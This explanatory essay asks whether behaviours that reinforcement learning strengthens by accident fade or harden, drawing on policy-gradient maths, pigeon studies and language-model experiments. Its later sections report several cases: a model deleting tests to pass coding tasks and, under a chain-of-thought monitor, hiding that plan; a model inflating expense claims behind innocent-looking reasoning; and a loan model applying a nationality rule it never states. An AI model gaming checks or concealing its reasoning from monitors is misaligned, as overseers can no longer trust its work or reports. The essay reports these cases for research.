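# Whether accidentally reinforced behaviors wash out or harden into stable habits

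## How reward can reinforce behavior that did not earn it

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as an animal, a robot controller or a language model, by rewarding it when an attempt goes well. The reward makes whatever the agent did beforehand more likely, including behavior that did not cause the reward. An update that strengthens such behavior is called an accidental reinforcement. These updates happen all the time in ordinary training, and people disagree about whether they later cancel out or leave the agent with useless habits.

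Suppose a language model is being trained on arithmetic problems. In each episode, or rollout, it reads a problem, writes some working and gives an answer. A checker returns a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At the start of training, the model solves half of its problems, and in about one episode in five it writes the word "okay" twice before the working. The repeated word doesn't affect whether the answer is right, and the checker evaluates only the answer.

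The model's policy assigns a probability to each action in each situation, and the model picks its words at random according to those probabilities. In this example, the only choice that matters is whether to repeat the word, which the model does with probability p = 0.20. Training usually adjusts the logit θ, the log-odds of the behavior, rather than p itself, because θ can take any value while p must stay between 0 and 1. The two are related by p = 1/(1+e^(−θ)), so a probability of 0.20 corresponds to a logit of about −1.39, and a probability of 0.5 to a logit of 0.

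Entropy measures how much randomness remains in the choice. It is one bit when the model repeats the word half the time, 0.72 bits when it does so 20% of the time, and zero when it always or never does.

### One update, worked through

A policy gradient method raises the log-probability of what the agent did in proportion to how well the episode went. The original version is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set out for small networks of randomly firing units. For a single yes-or-no choice the rule is short:

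Δθ = α (r − b)(y − p)

Here r is the reward, b is the baseline (the reward expected before the attempt), and r − b is the advantage. The term y is 1 if the model repeated the word and 0 if it did not. The learning rate, α, sets the size of the step.

Suppose the model repeats "okay" and then gets the answer right. It solves half of its problems, so the baseline is 0.5 and the advantage is 0.5. With α = 1, which is far too large for practical use but keeps the arithmetic simple, the logit rises by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, from −1.39 to −0.99. The probability of repeating the word rises from 0.20 to 0.27, and a second such coincidence would raise it to 0.35. The first update also raises entropy, from 0.72 to 0.84 bits, because the choice is now closer to even. Entropy would start to fall only once the model repeated the word more often than not.

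If the answer had been wrong, the same rule would have lowered the logit by 0.4 and the probability to 0.14. The rule also changes the logit in episodes without the repeated word, lowering it by 0.1 after a right answer and raising it by 0.1 after a wrong one. Williams proved that these updates average out to the true gradient of expected reward, which is zero for a word that doesn't affect the score. The argument that accidentally reinforced behaviors wash out starts from this result.

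Because of the factor (y − p), accidental reinforcement is also stronger for rarer behaviors. If the model repeats a word that it repeats in only 1% of episodes (p = 0.01), a success moves the logit by 0.99 times the advantage, compared with 0.01 times the advantage for a word it repeats in 99% of episodes.

### Credit for the whole episode

The formula has no term for whether the word helped. In a real episode, the model makes hundreds or thousands of choices and receives one reward at the end. For tasks like this, Williams's episodic version of the rule adds up the contributions from every step and multiplies the sum by a single advantage. He attributed the method's slow learning to its "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times".

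The same thing happens in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for training language models on problems with checkable answers. In GRPO, the model attempts one problem several times, and the group's average reward is the baseline. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derived the method from REINFORCE and traced how it assigns credit. Reward arrives only at the end, so the reward still to come is the same at every point in the attempt. The baseline is also the same for the whole group. The advantage is the reward still to come minus the baseline, so it is the same for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the attempt.

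If two of eight attempts are right, each of those two has an advantage of 0.75. The multiplication step that decided the answer gets 0.75, and so does the second "okay". Mishra and colleagues point out that a success reinforces "irrelevant preamble and filler" along with the one step that mattered.

In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy complained that when a model takes several wrong turns before reaching the right answer, training raises the probability of every wrong turn along with the rest. He described learning from one final score as "sucking supervision through a straw".

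Researchers have long known this difficulty as the credit-assignment problem, and they have many partial remedies. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) lists several, including methods that split a response into segments and score each one separately. In *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) weight each token by how far its update points toward higher reward according to a separate reward model, and their method beat GRPO in all four settings they tried. Still, the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes one shared advantage per response as the current default. Scoring segments also only reduces the problem, because a useless word inside a successful segment is reinforced along with the rest.

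### Skinner's pigeons

The idea that reward could build a habit by coincidence is older than any of these algorithms. In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), the psychologist B. F. Skinner described feeding pigeons at regular intervals, whatever they were doing. He kept each bird at 75 percent of its well-fed weight and put it in a cage for a few minutes a day. A hopper offered food for five seconds at a time, typically every 15 seconds. Six of the eight birds developed rituals so distinct that two observers' counts of them matched exactly. One bird turned counter-clockwise two or three times between feedings, another repeatedly thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums.

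Skinner explained this as a feedback loop. If a bird happens to be turning when the hopper arrives, it turns more, so it is more likely to be turning at the next feeding too. Extinction, the weakening of a response that goes unrewarded, works against this loop. Skinner thought the outcome depended on the interval between feedings, with 15 seconds being very effective and one minute much less so. Once a habit existed, though, he could lengthen the interval, in one case to two minutes, and the habit showed no sign of weakening.

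One of Skinner's birds developed a ritual that began as a sharp movement of the head and changed over many hours into a hop from the right foot to the left. When Skinner switched the feeder off, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it had mostly stopped. The hop returned when he switched the feeder on again. After a second extinction, the bird began walking about the cage instead, and the hop never reappeared. One would expect such a change if chance determines which habit forms.

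Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure with much closer observation. They fed four pigeons regardless of behavior, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds, and sorted what the birds did into 16 kinds of activity. Soon after food, the birds turned, flapped or wandered, each in its own way. Just before the next feeding, nearly all of them came to peck at the wall that held the hopper.

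Skinner's account has trouble explaining how the pecking began. In the early sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the hopper opening, so food followed that behavior most often. If reward simply strengthened whatever preceded it, this behavior would have become the habit. Instead, it stopped abruptly and pecking replaced it. One bird switched between the seventh and eighth sessions, with no pecking before that. Staddon and Simmelhag proposed that a pigeon expecting food comes to do what pigeons do with food. They did not think this explained every case, since other laboratories had seen rituals besides pecking that lasted for considerable periods.

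Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, tested the accident explanation more directly. Their birds mostly did not peck, but behaved almost identically, stepping from side to side along the hopper wall, bobbing their heads and bumping the wall with their breasts. Habits formed by chance should have varied more between birds. Timberlake and Lucas then trained two birds to peck the wall for food and two to turn in circles, and afterwards moved all four to food on a 15-second timer. By Skinner's account, the trained behavior should have persisted because it would keep coinciding with food. Instead, it declined rapidly, and the usual stepping and bobbing replaced it.

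Timberlake and Lucas also repeated Skinner's extinction test. After 12 sessions without food, four birds went back to the same wall-directed behavior, whereas Skinner's bird had switched to a new one. In another experiment, a bird lost its next feeding if it stood at the hopper wall. All four birds developed the wall-directed behavior anyway. Three later replaced it with something else, and the fourth kept doing it. They concluded that regular feeding elicits a set of food-getting movements that pigeons already have.

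Each group had four birds, and rewards had some effect on the details of their behavior. Timberlake and Lucas also granted that they could not rule out with certainty that accidental reward helps maintain a behavior once food has elicited it. Even so, their results make Skinner's pigeons weak evidence that accidentally reinforced behaviors become lasting habits.

The criticism applies only partly to software. Researchers disputed whether accidental reinforcement had occurred in pigeons at all, and nobody could inspect the pigeons' learning rule to check. In REINFORCE and GRPO, the rule is a few lines of code, and accidental reinforcement certainly occurs. But it may not be the cause of a particular habit. A language model might say "okay" twice because a lot of the text it first learned from does so, and a high rate of the habit after training would then be weak evidence that reward caused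 it.

### Neutral, costly and useful behaviors

An accidental habit can be neutral, slightly harmful or slightly useful, and arguments about such habits often mix up these cases. The repeated "okay" is neutral, meaning expected reward is the same with or without it. If a length limit cut off a few of the longer answers, the model might solve 49 percent of problems when it repeats the word and 50 percent when it does not, and the habit would be slightly harmful. If the extra words gave the model a little more computation before it committed to an answer, it might solve 51 percent when it repeats the word, and the habit would be slightly useful.

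Under the rule above, the logit changes by an average of α × p(1 − p) × D per episode, where D is the difference the behavior makes to expected reward. For the version that slightly lowers expected reward, at p = 0.20, this is a decrease of 0.0016. A single lucky coincidence moved the logit by 0.4, which is 250 times as much, but the average change stays negative for as long as the behavior lowers expected reward and the model still varies its behavior. For a neutral habit, the average change is zero.

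So if a habit that lowers reward disappears, that is weak evidence that neutral habits will too. And a habit that survives because it helps in some unnoticed way is not an accident that stuck. A behavior can also change category during training. A new length penalty would immediately make the repeated word lower reward, and reasoning that once correlated with reward may stop helping the model answer, which is known as vestigial reasoning.

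Here, a behavior washes out if it disappears or returns to the rate it had before the accidental reinforcement. In the example, the model would stop repeating the word or go back to repeating it in one episode out of five. A behavior hardens if it becomes nearly certain and stays that way under further training. If the model kept repeating the word in 35 percent of episodes, the behavior would have neither washed out nor hardened.

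Some expect accidentally reinforced behaviors to fade, because over many episodes a behavior that does not affect the score is weakened as much as it is strengthened. Another view is that they often become stable habits, because training can end before these effects cancel out, behavior that carries no penalty drifts at random, and an agent that has settled on a habit stops trying to act without it.

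*A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) describes two similar urn models, one in which early accidents last and one in which they do not. In the first, Pólya's urn, there is one red ball and one black ball at the start. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same color. The share of red balls settles at a random value, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Economists call this lock-in. In the second model, each draw also adds some balls of the other color. The share of red then always settles at one half, even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the color drawn and only one of the other. A neutral word under REINFORCE matches neither urn exactly. A failed episode can undo what a successful one did, and a fixed learning rate does not make later steps smaller relative to the total, as happens when an urn fills up.

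## The case that accidental reinforcement washes out

Those who expect accidental habits to fade argue that the average update for a neutral behavior is zero. They add that most useless behavior slightly lowers reward, and that even a small reduction will eliminate it.

### The average update

The derivation starts from the REINFORCE rule, Δθ = α(r − b)(y − p). Let μ1 be the average reward in episodes with the repeated word and μ0 the average reward in episodes without it. The word appears with probability p, and in those episodes y = 1 and the average change is α(μ1 − b)(1 − p). It is absent with probability 1 − p, and then y = 0 and the average change is α(μ0 − b)(−p). Multiplying each change by its probability and adding the two gives

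αp(1 − p)(μ1 − b) − αp(1 − p)(μ0 − b) = αp(1 − p)(μ1 − μ0)

The baseline cancels, and the average update depends on μ1 − μ0, the difference the behavior makes to expected reward. If the behavior is neutral, this difference is zero, and so is the average update, whatever the rate p.

The arithmetic example from before, with p = 0.20 and half of the answers right, shows how the cancellation works. With α = 1, the possible outcomes are:

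| Episode | Share of episodes | Change in logit, b = 0.5 | Change in logit, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word repeated, answer right | 10% | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| Word repeated, answer wrong | 10% | −0.4 | 0 |
| No repeat, answer right | 40% | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| No repeat, answer wrong | 40% | +0.1 | 0 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 |

Lucky episodes with the word raise the logit. Lucky episodes without it are four times as common, but each lowers the logit by only a quarter as much, so the two effects cancel on average, with or without a baseline. A baseline of 0.5 does reduce the noise, lowering the standard deviation of a single update from 0.28 to 0.2.

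The cancellation holds even if the word tends to accompany success for some unrelated reason. Suppose half of the problems are easy, and the model solves 90 percent of the easy ones and 10 percent of the hard ones. Suppose it also repeats "okay" on 60 percent of its attempts at easy problems and 10 percent of its attempts at hard ones. Answers that follow a repeated "okay" will then be right 79 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for the rest. The gap comes from the difficulty of the problems, though someone reading the transcripts might well conclude that the word helps. It doesn't bias the update, because the term (y − p) compares the model's choice with its usual rate on the same problem. On an easy problem, with a baseline of 0.5, the 60 percent of episodes with the word raise the logit by an average of 0.16 each, and the 40 percent without it lower the logit by an average of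 0.24 each, so the total effects cancel exactly.

### From the average to a single run

Even if the average over all possible runs is zero, a particular run might end up far from zero. To show that individual runs stay close, the argument relies on stochastic approximation, the theory of processes that take many small, noisy steps.

Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro introduced the theory in 1951. They wanted to find the setting of a dial at which some quantity averages zero, when every reading of the quantity is noisy. Their method is to take a reading, move the dial slightly in the direction it suggests, and repeat with smaller and smaller moves. REINFORCE works in the same way, with each episode giving a noisy reading of the gradient. As *Fast Compute for ML Optimization* (2026) explains, the classical proof that such a method converges places two conditions on the step sizes α₁, α₂, α₃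 and so on:

Σαₙ = ∞ and Σαₙ² < ∞

The steps must add up to infinity so that the dial can reach the right setting from any starting point. Their squares must have a finite sum because the variance of the accumulated noise grows with that sum. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy both conditions, since their sum has no limit and their squares add up to about 1.64. Steps of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on shrink too fast, and the dial may stall before it reaches the right setting. A constant step fails the second condition, so the noise keeps accumulating.

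For the repeated word, one update with α = 1 has a standard deviation of 0.2. If the learning rate shrinks as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of about 0.26, however long training lasts. A model that started out repeating the word in 20 percent of episodes would typically end up repeating it in 16 to 24 percent.

The prediction is stronger for a behavior that lowers reward. Pemantle's lemma covers processes that meet the two conditions and have noise of limited size. If the average push throughout a range is downward by at least some fixed amount, the process eventually stays out of any smaller range inside it. For a harmful habit, the average push on the logit is downward everywhere. The noise adds up to a finite total, while the downward push can add up without limit, so the logit keeps falling and the habit vanishes.

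The ODE method, named after ordinary differential equations, offers another way to see this. It replaces every noisy update with its average, which gives a smooth path, and then measures how far the real run strays from it. *The ODE Method for Asymptotic Statistics in Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the noisy updates as a version of Euler's method, a standard way of tracing a curve in short straight steps. Euler's method tolerates measurement noise, and the run follows the curve more closely as the steps get smaller.

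The table below shows this for a slightly harmful version of the word, which lowers the share of problems the model solves from 50 percent to 49. Each row has a smaller learning rate than the one above and proportionally more episodes, so the average change is the same in every row. The figures are approximate because the calculation keeps p fixed at 0.20.

| Learning rate | Episodes | Average change in logit | Typical random change |
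|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | −0.16 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | −0.16 | 0.63 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | −0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | −0.16 | 0.06 |

Chance has a much larger effect than the habit's drawback in the first row, but a clearly smaller one in the last. A neutral word would have an average change of zero in every row and nearly the same random change, so with small enough steps its rate would barely move. After a lucky streak, however, its rate would not return to the original level on average, and whether it did in a single run would depend on random drift.

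### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on unbiased updates, enough training steps and an agent that keeps sampling both options.

The updates are unbiased only if the baseline does not depend on the choice being evaluated, a condition Williams built into his proof. Suppose a faulty baseline were 0.6 in episodes with the repeated word and 0.5 in episodes without it. Even though the word is neutral, the average update would be −0.016 per episode, ten times the average update against a habit that lowers accuracy by one percentage point. The algorithms that companies use also clip and rescale their updates, and researchers have tested the effect of this by training models on random rewards.

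Continued sampling matters because an agent that never tries doing without a habit cannot learn that it would do as well or better without it. Williams pointed to this problem in the linear reward-inaction rule, a method related to REINFORCE that adjusts the probability p directly instead of the logit. Every time the agent takes an action and earns a reward of 1, the probability of taking the other action shrinks by a constant factor. With a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred such rewards in a row reduce it from 50 percent to about 0.001 percent, and the agent may then never try the other action again. The rule always settles on a single action eventually, and it has some chance of settling on the worse one. Williams conjectured that REINFORCE algorithms had a similar flaw, though he expected the chance of settling on the worse action to be "comfortably small" in most cases.

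Later work ruled this out for bandit problems, a simple case in which the agent faces the same choice repeatedly and receives an immediate reward each time. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied the version that adjusts logits. It proved that an action's probability cannot fall faster than in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates, because the factor p(1 − p) makes updates smaller as the agent approaches certainty. Since the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... has no limit, the agent tries every action infinitely often. The paper also showed that the noise in the updates decreases as progress slows, so a constant learning rate can work without the shrinking steps of the classical theory.

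*Small steps no more* (2025) extended the proof to any constant learning rate, however large. The best action's probability goes to 1, so every worse action's probability goes to 0. This is good evidence that a harmful habit will eventually disappear. It doesn't cover neutral habits, because the proof assumes that no two actions have the same average reward, and a neutral habit has the same average reward as the alternative. The paper leaves such ties as an open question.

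Washing out can also take a long time. *Small steps no more* simulates a choice among four actions with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4. At learning rates of 1 and 10, all ten runs quickly settled on the best action. At a learning rate of 100, one run in ten was still far from the best action after a million steps, and at 1,000, three in ten were. In the stuck runs, the probability of choosing a worse action had come close to 1 early on, and the updates after that were tiny.

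A language model is also much more complicated than a bandit problem. It makes thousands of choices with the same parameters, so a change made for one situation can affect others. Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* that reinforcement learning has no guarantees of global convergence outside tabular settings, in which the agent stores a separate value for each situation. The bandit proofs therefore support the wash-out view by analogy. The result that a neutral behavior gets an average update of zero is more general, and for REINFORCE it holds for networks of any size.

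### Larger batches

Individual updates can be extremely noisy even when they are unbiased. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Analysis of Policy Gradient Algorithms*, by Roberts and Tedrake, studies a method that changes all of an agent's parameters slightly at random, then moves toward changes that improved the result and away from changes that made it worse. With normally distributed changes, this is a form of REINFORCE. For N parameters, the part of the update that goes in a useful direction is on average 3/(N − 1) times as large as the rest, measured by squared length. That is one third with ten parameters and about three millionths with a million. When the measurements of performance were also very noisy, learning began to resemble a random walk.

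The usual remedy is to average the update over a batch of episodes before changing the model. Coincidences in different episodes are mostly unrelated, so many cancel out. The noise falls with the square root of the batch size. In the example of the repeated word, the standard deviation of an update falls from 0.2 with one episode to 0.025 with 64 and 0.006 with 1,024.

Measurements on real language models come close to this prediction. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked the size of the gradient, a rough measure of its noise, in GRPO and the related method PPO (proximal policy optimization). Between 64 and 1,024 prompts per batch, the gradient shrank roughly as the batch size to the power −0.468, where pure noise would give −0.5. The relationship broke down at the largest batches, where noise no longer dominated.

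Some of this benefit disappears if the learning rate also goes up, and the same paper criticizes enlarging the batch without raising the rate. Its experiments increased the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size. Under plain REINFORCE, quadrupling the batch halves the noise in each update, and doubling the learning rate restores it. The run makes only a quarter as many updates for the same number of episodes, so the accumulated noise still falls by half. Without the higher learning rate, it would fall by three quarters.

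The number of distinct problems in a batch can also matter. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) found that batches with eight attempts per prompt consistently gave noisier gradients than batches of the same size with one attempt per prompt, especially when the prompts came from several domains. If a habit helps on some problems and hurts on others, a batch with few distinct problems could therefore push its rate up or down by chance, even if the effects cancel over the whole training set. This extra noise would not affect a word that makes no difference on any problem.

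Game developers have used larger batches to prevent accidental habits. Iskander, Alonso and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions*, trained computer-controlled players for a three-against-three skating game. To encourage teamwork, they gave every member of a team the same reward and penalized the whole team whenever its opponents scored or made progress. A player could therefore be rewarded for something a teammate did across the arena. Iskander and colleagues wrote that this made the players "susceptible to superstition" and that they increased the batch size to prevent it.

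They also masked unavailable actions, such as a move that a player had just used and could not yet repeat. Choosing such an action would have had no effect, so a superstition could easily have formed around it. They described masking as essential. Training was unstable without it, and when they used penalties, the players eventually stopped doing anything. They reported neither the sizes of the larger batches nor a comparison with smaller ones. The report shows that practitioners accepted the averaging argument and acted on it, but it gives little evidence of how well the remedy worked.

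### The cost of useless behavior

Perfectly neutral behavior may be rare. A robot that waves its arm before picking up a box takes longer and might knock something over. A language model that writes a pointless paragraph uses more tokens and has more chances to make an error. If any of this lowers expected reward, the average update makes the habit less likely.

This only works if the accidental behavior lowers the reward. Extra tokens cost money for the company that runs the model, but the checker in the arithmetic example grades only the answer, so they don't lower the reward until the response is long enough to hit a limit.

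A length penalty changes this by subtracting a small amount of reward for each token. If the penalty is 0.0001 per token, a useless passage of 500 tokens lowers the reward by 0.05, five times as much as the slightly harmful habit above. Two extra tokens lower it by only 0.0002, so at the same rate p, the pressure against the long passage is 250 times as strong. A length penalty should therefore be much better at removing long digressions than at removing a repeated "okay", and should remove them sooner.

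The effect of length penalties came up in a discussion on the online forum LessWrong. The post *Vestigial reasoning in RL* argues that much of what a model writes in its chain of thought, the text before its answer, is left over from earlier in training and no longer helps. One of its examples is a model that approves or rejects loan applications and gets more reward for following a hidden rule, such as approving Canadians. Early in training, writing that the applicant is Canadian would help by making approval more likely. Later, the model could learn to apply the rule without writing anything. The text would then neither help nor hurt, so there would be no reason for training to remove it.

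To test whether the trained model still needed its reasoning, the researcher Andy Arditi made it answer immediately. The model normally followed the rule 99.5 percent of the time. Without reasoning, it did so 73.6 percent of the time with the original prompt and 81.3 percent with a prompt that did not ask for reasoning. The post attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. The drop could also mean that the reasoning text still helped with some applications, and so was not entirely vestigial.

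One commenter doubted that useless reasoning would survive training that had a strong length penalty, rewarded only the outcome, and used the same kinds of inputs as the later tests. The commenter suspected that every known example failed to meet at least one of these conditions. Some models, such as DeepSeek's R1, reason at excessive length because their training had no length penalty. The commenter guessed that where many tokens did not help, such reasoning "mostly gets eliminated".

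The post's author agreed that a length penalty would probably fix the problem, and predicted that the loan model would end up writing no reasoning at all. The author still advised against it, because it might teach models to pack hidden meaning into fewer words. The two largely agreed on the conditions under which useless text would disappear, and differed mostly over how often those conditions hold. Neither offered an experiment with a length penalty to test the prediction.

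*Side effects of length penalty in RL* reports such an experiment, but it measured how often a model's reasoning acknowledged a hint to the answer that was included in the question. Models trained with a length penalty acknowledged the hint more often, as one would expect if the penalty removed text that had little to do with how the model reached its answer. But a model could also acknowledge more hints without writing less useless text, so this result only indirectly supports the claim that a length penalty removes useless text.

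A length penalty also discourages useful reasoning. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* compared several ways of controlling length on mathematics and programming tasks. Reinforcement learning tended to make the reasoning longer, but accuracy was highest at an intermediate length. Reasoning beyond that length lowered accuracy, so it reduced reward even without a penalty. Cutting below that length also lowered accuracy, so a penalty strong enough to remove every useless word could remove some reasoning that the model needs.

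## The case that accidental habits stay

Training removes a useless habit when the habit lowers reward. Those who expect accidental habits to stay argue that many never lower reward, so training doesn't remove them. Most of the evidence comes from language models, which often write reasoning that seems to have no effect on their answers.

### Leftover reasoning

In *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025), Caleb Biddulph argues that accidental habits can stay. Biddulph had expected training to make chains of thought efficient, so that every token helped. But because training reinforces everything in a successful attempt, including tokens that didn't help, Biddulph now compares it to evolution, which can wire a retina backwards or leave vestigial organs.

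The loan task, in which a hidden rule rewards the model for approving Canadians, illustrates how a phrase could stop affecting reward but remain in the model's output. Suppose that early in training the model approves 90 percent of Canadian applicants when it has written that nationality matters, and 50 percent when it has not. Writing the phrase then raises expected reward by 0.4. If the model writes it in 10 percent of episodes, the average update raises the phrase's logit by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.036 per episode, with a learning rate of 1. Meanwhile, training strengthens a direct link between the applicant's nationality and the answer. Once the model approves nearly every Canadian with or without the phrase, the difference in reward is close to zero and so is the average update, so training no longer makes the phrase more common but doesn't make it rarer either.

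Biddulph describes a race between the two routes to the answer. The phrase's final frequency depends on how often the model wrote it at the start and how soon the direct route caught up. Biddulph writes that the mix of the two routes is "ossified forever" when training converges. That is slightly overstated, since the rate of a neutral phrase can still drift at random.

The same reasoning might explain a result from Anthropic. Its researchers leaked the expected answer into a multiple-choice test, and the model used the leak while inventing other reasons for its choice. Training on outcomes made the model mention the leak slightly more often, but the improvement soon stopped. Biddulph attributes this to the model having learned to use the leak without writing about it.

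In Biddulph's summary, training keeps text that was correlated with reward, whether or not the text caused it. Correlation and causation are harder to separate in a language model than this suggests. The model draws each word at random given the words before it, so on any one application a phrase can be correlated with success, on average, only if writing it changes what comes next. Unless this was coincidence, the phrase about Canadians spread because it earned reward, which makes it a leftover of useful behavior rather than a product of accidental reinforcement. It is still relevant to whether accidental habits last, because the average update for a neutral phrase is zero however the phrase became common.

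Another of Biddulph's examples is an OpenAI experiment with programming tasks that a model could pass by deleting the tests. When OpenAI rewarded only the outcome, the model wrote a short plan to delete the tests and carried it out. When a monitor also penalized any mention of such a plan, the model wrote a long attempt to solve the problem, added the words "or test adapted to behavior", and then deleted the tests.

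Biddulph suggests that the long attempt dates from early in training, when the model deleted the tests only after failing to solve the problem. Without a monitor, the model sometimes wrote about deleting the tests straight away. This worked more reliably than trying to solve the problem first, so the attempt disappeared. With the monitor, the model almost never wrote openly about deletion, so it rarely tried skipping the useless attempt, and the habit stayed. Biddulph calls this account speculative and says the two runs might have differed by chance.

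A commenter on the post reported a more direct test, in which they trained a model to file expense claims, rewarding larger payouts and penalizing any explicit plan to lie. The model learned to inflate its claims after innocent-looking reasoning, and kept inflating them when the commenter deleted the reasoning. The commenter gave no figures, and the penalty had helped shape the reasoning, so this was not ordinary training on outcomes.

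Filing an inflated claim and approving Canadians take no reasoning. On harder tasks, Biddulph expects only some of the written reasoning to be left over from habit. A model might be able to do five steps of a twenty-step proof at once and still write out all twenty.

### The loan-approval experiment

Andy Arditi and colleagues described the original loan experiment in *Do models say what they learn?* (2025). They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model with seven billion parameters, using GRPO with eight attempts per application. Each invented applicant had an age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. The hidden rule was to approve every Canadian and reject every American.

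A correct recommendation earned up to 2 points. The model could earn another half point for a valid recommendation, and another half point for putting its reasoning and recommendation in the right format. It was therefore rewarded for including a reasoning section, whatever it wrote there.

The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps and then followed it for 99.5 percent of 2,000 new applicants. It mentioned nationality in 42.8 percent of responses before training and 43.9 percent afterwards, usually while restating the application, and never gave it as a reason. Instead, it interpreted the other facts to fit its decision. One 65-year-old man spent $1,090 a year more than he earned. The model called this a minor concern when he was Canadian, but warned of a relatively high risk of default when he was American.

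The rate of mentions stayed steady, as one would expect for a neutral phrase whose average update is zero. However, training also included a small penalty for moving away from the original model, which would hold neutral phrases near their starting rates.

Arditi and colleagues also tried rules based on gender, age, education, occupation and net income. The model tended to mention an attribute more often after training if mentioning it had correlated with correct answers beforehand, and less often if it had correlated with wrong ones. Most of these changes were small. The largest was for gender, which the model mentioned in about 75 percent of responses before training and 98 percent after. That is close to a hardened habit, though mentioning gender may have helped the model apply a rule about gender.

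When Arditi tested the model without reasoning, it still followed the rule 73.6 or 81.3 percent of the time, depending on the prompt. Biddulph called the model's reasoning vestigial for this reason. The model had almost always followed the rule before, so about the same percentages of its answers did not change.

Random guessing would follow the rule half the time, so these figures are less impressive than they look. If the model knew the answer for some applicants and guessed for the rest, it would need to know 47 percent of the answers to score 73.6 percent, and 63 percent of them to score 81.3 percent. By that measure, it could do only about half of the task, or somewhat more, without writing anything first.

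Another test gives a stronger reason to think the reasoning affected the recommendations. Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 responses whose reasoning did not mention nationality, changed the applicant's nationality in the application, and had the model make its recommendation again from the same reasoning. If the reasoning had no effect, every recommendation should have flipped, but about 85 percent stayed the same. That fell to 75 percent when they let the model add more reasoning before it answered, and to 37 percent when they deleted the second half of the reasoning and let the model write a new ending.

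The model's answer therefore mostly followed the text, even though the text never mentioned the fact the rule depended on. A commenter offered an explanation that preserves part of Biddulph's view. The model may settle on an answer as soon as it reads the nationality, write justifications for it, and then read the answer back from them because they are a reliable guide to it. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) calls this pattern post-hoc rationalization.

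The commenter predicted that the model's reliance on its own excuses "would wash away in the long run", because a model that answered directly from the nationality couldn't be misled by them. But the pressure to change would be weak. Accuracy was already 99.5 percent, so ignoring the excuses could add at most half a percentage point, which is half the loss from the slightly harmful "okay". Neither side trained the model for longer to test the prediction.

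Arditi and colleagues described the research as preliminary, and it covers a single small model. Companies train chat models to avoid judging people by nationality, which may be why this model never stated the rule.

### Strange text and its possible causes

A human reader can follow the loan model's reasoning, but some models also write passages that make no sense. One passage from OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, includes the words "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade".

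In *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, 1a3orn (2025) lists six possible causes of strange text in chains of thought. The one closest to accidental reinforcement is that such text is a spandrel, biologists' term for a trait that arose as a by-product of something else. 1a3orn imagines a model that reasons well, happens to repeat a word, and then gets the right answer. The training update reinforces both the reasoning and the repetition, so the model is more likely to repeat a word the next time it reasons that way.

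This explains how a spandrel could start, but if the stumble is neutral, other episodes cancel the effect on average. The stumble would become a habit only if chance reinforced it repeatedly, or if the update for good reasoning also made stumbling more likely through shared parameters.

The first rival explanation is that the model develops a more efficient language by using ordinary words in special senses, which over time become a private vocabulary that helps it think in fewer tokens. Another is that strange text clears the context, so that when a model is stuck in a repetitive line of thought, it can write a few hundred tokens of filler, after which the old line of thought has less influence on what it writes next.

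The text might also be deliberately obscure, to hide the model's reasoning from readers. 1a3orn finds this implausible unless developers reward or penalize the model for the contents of its chain of thought. Another possibility is that the model's language drifts naturally when nothing holds it to ordinary English, much as languages on isolated islands change without becoming any better.

The last explanation is that the model has learned several routines that each work well alone but interfere when a question triggers more than one. 1a3orn compares this to putting the milk in the cupboard and the cereal in the fridge while distractedly making coffee and breakfast.

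One way to compare these explanations is to delete the strange text and see how much worse the model does. In the table below, the predictions in the first three rows are 1a3orn's, and those in the other three follow from the explanations themselves.

| Explanation | Effect of deleting the strange text | Other expected signs |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient language | Large loss of accuracy | Word frequencies follow the pattern found in human languages |
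| Spandrel | Little or no loss | The strange tokens have little influence on other tokens |
| Clearing the context | Some loss | Long blocks of filler, with fewer in models that can use tools |
| Deliberate obfuscation | Large loss if the text carries hidden reasoning | More strange text when the model expects people to read it |
| Natural drift | The same loss as deleting ordinary words with the same meaning | Requiring normal language costs no accuracy |
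| Conflicting routines | Little loss, or a gain | More strange text on unusual combinations of topics |

### Testing the explanations

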